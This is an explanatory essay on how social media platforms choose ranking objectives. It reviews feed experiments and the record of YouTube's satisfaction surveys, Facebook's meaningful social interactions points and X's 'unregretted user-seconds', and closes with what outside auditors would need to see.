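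The two accounts differ on how the third feed worked. Northwestern University describes it as making toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight describes it as lowering the volume of certain accounts regardless of what they wrote. If the first description is right, toxicity fell partly because the ranking was designed to reduce it. If the second is right, the experiment is evidence that a few accounts cause much of the toxicity, and a company could reduce it without judging any post.

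Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or outraged posts, even when the engagement feed showed them more of these posts. Brady thinks that small groups produce most of these posts and most of the reactions to them, and that engagement rankings spread them to everyone else. This weakens the defence that such rankings give people what they want, at least where one user's feed depends on other users' reactions. But Bluesky's users lean left, and Bluesky is much smaller than X, so the share of users who produce and react to such posts may differ on other platforms.

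### Five rankings over six months

The largest of these experiments began as a competition to design rankings that would ease political hostility. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. For each participant, a browser extension either applied one of the five rankings to the feeds on all three platforms or left them unchanged.

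Affective polarization, the difference between how people feel about their own political party and the other one, fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings, or about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an earlier ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, which found a shift of about 2 points after researchers moved hostile political posts up or down.

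But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. They answered questions about whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection with someone, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly or seen content that was bad for the world. The table shows three of the rankings, with effects in standard deviations.

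| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved compassionate or curious posts up and insulting or outraged ones down | −0.042 | No significant change |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news organizations | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

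The other two rankings didn't significantly reduce polarization. One rewarded constructive posts without penalizing toxic ones, and the second replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that more news about the other side may just be "a downer". The team also hadn't tested the rankings on users beforehand, as a company would have. People who got the extra news were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, which weakens the case for accepting a gloomier feed in exchange for better-informed users. The five rankings together had no significant effect on well-being either.

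These effects are small considering how far the rankings moved posts. The two rankings that only reordered posts moved each one by about 30 per cent of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50. But a reader who scrolls through all 50 sees the same posts in any order, so reordering matters most for people who stop early. The extension also worked only on computers, so participants could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones.

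Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which makes the comparison between groups fairer, but those who stayed may have been unusually patient or interested in politics.

The new rankings barely changed how much time people spent on the platforms. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. An advertising business would therefore have little basis for claiming that such rankings would ruin it. The extra time on X doesn't show that its users benefited, since they also reported slightly worse experiences.

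### What changes when everybody's feed changes

An experiment on a few thousand scattered users can't show how a platform would change if everyone got the new ranking. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) notes that a treatment's effects can spread through participants' social networks to people who didn't receive it. If a new feed makes a participant calmer and he shares fewer angry posts, his friends' feeds improve a little too. Comparing him with a friend in the control group would then understate the new ranking's effect.

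Stray and colleagues expect a ranking to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopts it, partly because politicians and journalists would write more constructively to reach people. Creators might also learn to raise their scores without writing more constructively. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward posts for nuance, but dropped the idea because the model meant to detect it mostly responded to the length of comments. If a platform had used that model, creators could have raised their nuance scores by writing more.

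Researchers also can't easily learn what a ranking has done to people by switching it off. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 Americans. Over seven weeks, people who switched from the chronological feed to X's algorithm engaged more, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. This may be because people start following accounts the algorithm has shown them, and those accounts stay in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues say this limits their own comparison, because Twitter's ranking had probably influenced whom their participants followed.

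### When users' wishes conflict with other people's good

Some rankings seem to benefit both users and others. Brady's third feed was less toxic and somewhat more enjoyable. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes another recent experiment, in which an "intelligence" ranking made people's factual judgements more accurate than either engagement or random ranking did. More accurate beliefs help the person who holds them and anyone affected by that person's vote.

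Add News is a harder case because it reduced polarization but slightly worsened its users' experience. One effect can't be subtracted from the other, because a standard deviation of polarization and a standard deviation of experience measure different things. The benefit to others is also uncertain. Part of the narrower gap in feelings towards the two parties came from people feeling cooler towards their own, and the five rankings together had no significant effect on support for political violence or empathy with opponents. A company that owed loyalty only to Ana would have little reason to give her this feed unless she asked for it. If it also owed a duty to the public, it might have a reason to, but it should then tell her what the ranking is for.

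*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper conflict. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for some of the study's 664 users. Compared with the control group, these users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect.

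The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Many toxic posts came from people in the users' social circles, and most of the toxic political posts with a clear affiliation came from the users' own side. Hiding these posts also hid what people they knew were arguing about. The harm was greater for users who saw more posts from ordinary people than from big accounts, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics.

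This experiment was fairly small. Stray and colleagues also found that five rankings, one of which pushed toxic posts down without hiding them, had no significant effect on well-being. But if the result holds up, a company that hides abuse could make its readers slightly worse off while protecting the people it targets. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should leave toxic posts alone, since other research links online hatred to violence against minorities. They suggest covering such posts with a warning and letting users decide whether to look, or treating posts from ordinary people more leniently than those from influencers.

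Asking users what they want wouldn't have uncovered this problem, because people whose feeds no longer showed toxic posts were no more likely than others to report that their experience of social media had changed.

Giving users what they want can also leave a problem unsolved for other people. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users wanted, almost all of the drop in hostility came from users seeing fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on their own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Democrats and Republicans might both be quite happy with such a feed, even though each group would be reading abuse of the other.

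Milli and colleagues also tried a compromise. Suppose Ana says she would like to see more tweets like 14 of the 20, and the list has room for ten. Choosing the ten least hostile of the 14, instead of ten at random, takes other people into account and, by her own answers, leaves her no worse off. This version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side than the engagement and chronological lists did.

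The compromise works partly because the question allowed only coarse ratings, so many tweets tied. If Ana had rated every tweet from 1 to 100, there would have been few ties, and replacing a hostile tweet would usually have meant showing her one she wanted slightly less. The company would then have to decide how much of her benefit it could give up for the sake of others.

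## What happened when platforms changed their objectives

Researchers can reorder the feeds of a few thousand volunteers, but only the company that runs a platform can change the ranking for everybody. YouTube, Facebook and X have each announced an objective that they said would make users' time more worthwhile. Some of the evidence about the results comes from the companies, which have reason to publicize their successes. Leaked and court documents are more candid, but whistleblowers and lawyers chose which ones to release.

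"Objective" can also mean several things inside one company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the weights in a ranking formula from the measures a company uses to decide whether to launch a change, usually after an experiment of a week or two. Teams have further goals for the next six to twelve months, and there are company-wide goals such as revenue or daily users. So a company can add a measure of benefit to its ranking formula and still reject every change that reduces the time people spend.

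### YouTube's move from clicks to satisfaction

In 2011 YouTube's engineers noticed that people often clicked on a video without going on to watch it. Cristos Goodrow, who has long worked on the recommender, gives the example in a 2021 YouTube post of someone who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match, clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. A system that rewards clicks counts this as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the ranking, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention, meaning how many people keep using the service, rose in the long run.

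Watch time also has a weakness. Goodrow admits to having stayed up late watching random videos instead of using YouTube to learn a language or get better at cooking. Goodrow is describing the opportunity cost of watching some YouTube videos rather than others, not of watching YouTube rather than sleeping.

YouTube's answer was "valued watchtime", which counts the time a viewer spends on a video only if they rate it four or five stars out of five. YouTube collects these ratings by surveying some viewers. If Ana watches twelve minutes of a celebrity feud and gives it two stars, then watches a ten-minute guitar lesson and gives it five, her watch time is 22 minutes and her valued watchtime is 10. The measure still depends on minutes, so an hour she rates highly counts six times as much as ten minutes she rates highly, regardless of what else she might have done with the hour.

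According to a 2017 report in Arab News, YouTube began promoting videos based on predicted satisfaction that January. The engineers wanted to prevent the bad feeling people can have after hours of uninspired viewing.

YouTube sometimes overrides viewers' satisfaction, in effect treating accurate information as good for people whether or not they enjoy it. Goodrow points out that some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube demotes such videos using models trained on human evaluators' judgements. After this policy began in 2019, Americans' watch time on recommended "borderline" videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 per cent.

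### From a few answers to a score for every video

Since few viewers answer surveys, a company has to estimate what the rest would have said. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, describe a system that Google researchers tested on a large platform they don't name. About 2 per cent of users respond to its surveys, and only one interaction in thousands comes with an answer. The system works as follows:

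1. A neural network learns from people's behaviour to represent each user's current interests as a list of numbers, and each item as another list.
2. A smaller part of the network takes the two lists and learns to predict the user's rating, using only the cases in which someone answered. The engineers prevent this part from altering the lists, so a few answers can't disturb what the network has learned from a great deal of behaviour.
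3. This part then predicts a rating for every item that any user has consumed.
4. The system combines the predicted rating with engagement to form a reward, and learns to recommend items that lead to high rewards.

If people whose lists resemble Ana's gave the feud two stars, the model will probably predict a low rating from her, even if she has never answered a survey.

How a company combines the two parts of the reward matters as much as the prediction. Suppose the model predicts Ana's satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.2 for the feud and 0.7 for the guitar lesson. Multiplying satisfaction by minutes gives the feud 2.4 and the lesson 7. Adding three times her satisfaction to the minutes gives the feud 12.6 and the lesson 12.1, so the feud ranks first. Christakopoulou and colleagues allow for either method.

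They also analysed more than two million interactions that came with survey answers. Items that people had watched or read to the same extent often received very different ratings, so the answers contained information that behaviour didn't. In a live test, the new system led to significantly more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones.

At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues tested a similar design for seven days on 5.1 per cent of traffic. Across two parts of the app, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, and watch time rose by 0.6 and 0.5 per cent. They describe the extra time as a sign of "sustained user value", which is a lot to conclude from a week. Viewers may have stayed because the videos were better, but the figures could also include people who stayed too long. The test also does not show whether Kuaishou would have kept the design if satisfaction had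 risen and watch time had fallen. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a later paper on a short-video platform, takes bias in the satisfaction labels as its main problem and uses Li and colleagues' system as one of its starting points.

Outsiders can't tell how much weight YouTube gives to predicted satisfaction. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system with several competing objectives. The Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet issues, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, and cites a 2019 paper by Google engineers. In a 2025 interview reported by Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. Both Mozilla and Beaupré could be right. Goodrow writes that each signal's importance varies from person to person and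 that the system has no set formula, so the survey predictions might dominate the ranking or barely affect it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg gave Facebook's product managers a new goal. Until then they had tried to show people relevant posts, and now they were to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and expected users to spend less time on Facebook but get more value from it.

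Leaked documents revealed another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Promoting interaction could help with both problems, but the company needed a way to count it.

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points that Facebook settled on for the first half of 2018.

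| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five words. Facebook could then multiply its points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger still earned 9 points. If friends' interactions counted in full, a friend's photograph with 50 likes and three significant comments would earn 140 points, while a political post with 30 such insults between strangers would earn 270.

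While choosing the weights, Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who the other person was than about the type of interaction. But the survey mostly measured the benefit to people who post and comment. A long argument may be meaningful to the two people having it and still waste the time of three hundred others who scroll past it. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document didn't mention asking about the content of posts or comments.

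Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, soon complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading under the new formula while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. One successful BuzzFeed post, a list of things white people are guilty of saying, received 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. A 2019 report summarized by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

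Facebook's own analysts reached conclusions similar to those of the publishers and political parties, which had an interest in blaming the company. BuzzFeed, for example, had lost traffic. A November 2018 memo found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, both at BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and websites. Other Facebook researchers wrote that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshares. A Facebook spokesman replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before the change. That is true, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that the formula rewarded anger.

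Accounts differ on whether people spent less time on Facebook after the change. Hagey and Horwitz report that they did, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz quotes a 2019 internal note that lists increases in revenue and in the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The two accounts may cover different periods, or the decline may have been in other parts of Facebook, such as video. Either way, the change probably did not hurt the company much.

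The evidence about well-being is clearer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group who had kept the old one for six months. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but in the summer of 2018 many said the quality of their feeds had declined. These comparisons would not detect harm that reached both groups, such as angrier headlines that publishers wrote for everyone.

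### How the proxy replaced the goal

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) describe how companies typically try to improve recommenders. The companies identify something good or bad, find a way to measure it, then adjust the ranking to produce more or less of it. Facebook's problem was mostly the measurement. Contact with friends plausibly improves well-being, but comforting and abusive comments add equally to a comment count, and a publisher can raise the count by starting a fight.

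Facebook partly corrected the measure as the evidence came in. It cut the angry emoji's weight from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero in the autumn of 2020. A document about the last change describes a discussion with communications staff about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

A more important correction concerned "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening it reduced false content about politics and health, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed going further. After presenting the idea to Zuckerberg, she told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

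By that stage, managers were protecting the points for their own sake. They had been more flexible when the points conflicted with growth. In April 2018 Facebook found that the formula was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it mixed the formula with more video, which Zuckerberg had said was less good for people.

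### X and "unregretted user-seconds"

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, has said that X aims to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". In January 2025 he said that X was pushing too much negativity, which increased the total time people spent but not their unregretted time. This goal is better than plain watch time because time that users regret would count for nothing. It still rewards quantity, so three hours that a user didn't mind would count for more than twenty minutes that they loved.

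To put this goal into its ranking, X would have to estimate how likely a user is to regret a post and multiply the time spent on it by the chance that they won't. The published code does neither. The closest it comes to estimating regret is predicting whether the user will tap "not interested". The later changes that Mick and X's former head of product described only changed the weights on actions like this.

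X could still measure regret in ways its ranking code wouldn't reveal, for instance by surveying users and launching only the changes that improved their answers. But in his statements, Musk doesn't explain how X would measure regret, and without a survey question or a published figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether total regret has risen or fallen. A rough measurement wouldn't be hard to start, since Ahmed and colleagues made one with 21 volunteers and a short questionnaire.

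### Why sleep reminders kept people awake

A recommender that keeps learning can also undo a company's attempt to help. Luo and colleagues use this to explain why the sleep reminders, which 28 celebrities recorded for the short-video platform, failed. For a tenth of its users, the platform ranked these videos higher late at night until each user had received one. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed at most one in 400 of the videos a user received that day.

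During the campaign week, 18.5 per cent of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others, so the boost reached only about 16 extra people in every hundred. Late-night use rose by nearly 15 per cent on average, which implies a far larger rise among those 16. Luo and colleagues estimate that rise at 93 per cent. Eight weeks later, the treated group's late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

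According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender couldn't easily correct its mistakes about people's tastes. If it underestimated how much someone liked celebrity videos, it rarely showed them any, so it rarely received the responses that could correct the estimate. The reminders supplied that evidence, and the recommender changed what it showed those people after the campaign ended.

The contents of the feeds fit this account fairly well. Over the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9 per cent larger share of recommendations in the treated group, and books a 2.4 per cent smaller one. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained the most. In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, which suggests that it had become better at choosing videos within each. Luo and colleagues would have expected this increase mainly in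 related categories if the reminders had only advertised celebrities.

The researchers couldn't inspect the recommender itself, so they could only infer the mechanism. Awkwardly, celebrity videos' own share rose by only 0.6 per cent after the campaign. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the effect would be strongest for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

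A company that wanted the reminders to work could show them outside the feed or stop training the recommender on people's responses to them. Either way, it would give up information that makes the feed more engaging.

### Quality and retention

Some improvements do a company little harm in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues' review is based on a day-long workshop where people from seven large platforms compared their experience with public evidence. Most of the platforms ranked items partly by "quality", which the review defines as a score that stays the same whoever sees the item, such as a rating for clickbait or toxicity. Participants generally believed that using many of these scores in ranking increased long-term retention, even though high-quality items often attracted less engagement. The table shows two of the review's examples, with YouTube's 2012 change for comparison.

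| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | Views fell by 20 per cent | Retention rose |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes several quality scores for a random group of users | Impressions were up about 0.4 per cent after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |

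A company that judged these changes after two weeks would probably have rejected YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and welcomed Facebook's removal of quality scores. Some of the apparent conflict between user benefit and revenue may therefore come from running experiments that are too short.

Surveys gave more mixed results. Five of the seven platforms already used predicted answers to questions about single items. Several said that at least one of their prediction models was linked to long-term retention, but some of their other surveys were not. The review found no clear public evidence about such a link. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook reduced views of misinformation by 12 per cent by ranking political posts partly on whether users would say they were worth their time.

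Much of this evidence comes from people who work on ranking, and companies are more likely to talk about changes that succeeded. The review also shows why companies don't give up engagement. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months.

### When benefit costs money

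Some improvements lose more revenue than retention can recover. Suppose again that the company earns 2 units from Ana's full hour and 1 unit from twenty minutes. The shorter feed earns as much only if she visits at least twice as often or keeps using the app at least twice as long. If she is content with one visit an evening and was never going to leave, the company permanently loses half its income from her.

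Companies say they no longer think this way about time. At the Los Angeles trial in February 2026, a lawyer asked Zuckerberg about having told Congress that Instagram's staff had no goals for increasing the time people spent. Fortune (2026) reports that the lawyer produced internal documents that seemed to contradict his statement. Zuckerberg replied that Instagram used to have such goals but now focuses on "utility and value", according to the broadcaster KQ2. The court also saw a 2022 document of "milestones" that projected a rise in average use from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. That projection may not have been a target, but in another document Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent.

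Optional features let a company help some users at little cost to its revenue. Instagram offers teenagers a "Take a Break" reminder, and *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less than hoped* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1.8 per cent of them used it, according to documents in the states' case against Meta. Mosseri, Instagram's head, objected to the lawyer's emphasis on low usage, according to the Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). Low usage is weak evidence that teenagers don't want breaks, because usage also depends on the default setting. Another Meta document shows that 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35 per cent left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. A company that wanted the reminder to have a large effect would turn it on for everyone and let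 users switch it off.

OpenAI set itself a stricter test when it launched Sora, an app with a feed of AI-generated videos, in September 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they didn't, and OpenAI couldn't fix the problem, it would withdraw the service. This comes close to a public promise to meet the no-loss duty, as judged by users. In March 2026, a little less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it was closing the app, so hardly anyone had used it long enough to make that comparison.

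A promise like Altman's is easiest to keep while a service is new and its owner has other sources of income. For an established advertising business, the most likely reasons to keep a costly objective are external, such as liability for harmful design or the threat of a fine.

### What outsiders would need to see

Each company has withheld a different part of the evidence. X publishes its ranking code but not the results it uses to decide which changes to launch. YouTube describes its surveys but does not disclose how much weight it gives the predictions. Facebook did not release its outcome data, so in 2021, three years after the survey of 100,000 people, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues wrote that nobody had published any results from the change to meaningful social interactions.

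Outsiders can test some claims without a company's help. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used simulated users that watched many videos on one topic to study how well buttons such as "Not interested" let people correct their recommendations. An audit like this can show whether a button works, but not whether a feed benefits anyone, because simulated users gain and lose nothing by watching.

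To check that, an auditor would have to choose the survey questions. Otherwise, as participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop remarked, a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question to justify a ranking change it already wants. They also remarked that "worth your time" is a low bar. The auditor would also need a random group of users who kept the old ranking for months, and the company's record of past experiments. The most informative experiments would be those in which users' answers improved but revenue or time spent fell, along with what the company decided in each case.

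The auditor would also need to survey many people. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A common rule for experiments with two equal groups is that each group needs about 16/d² answers for a good chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. A difference of 0.05 therefore requires about 6,400 answers per group. If only 2 per cent of people respond, the auditor has to ask 320,000 users per group, or 8 million per group for a difference of 0.01. Few outsiders could reach that many people unless the company agreed to help or the law required it to.
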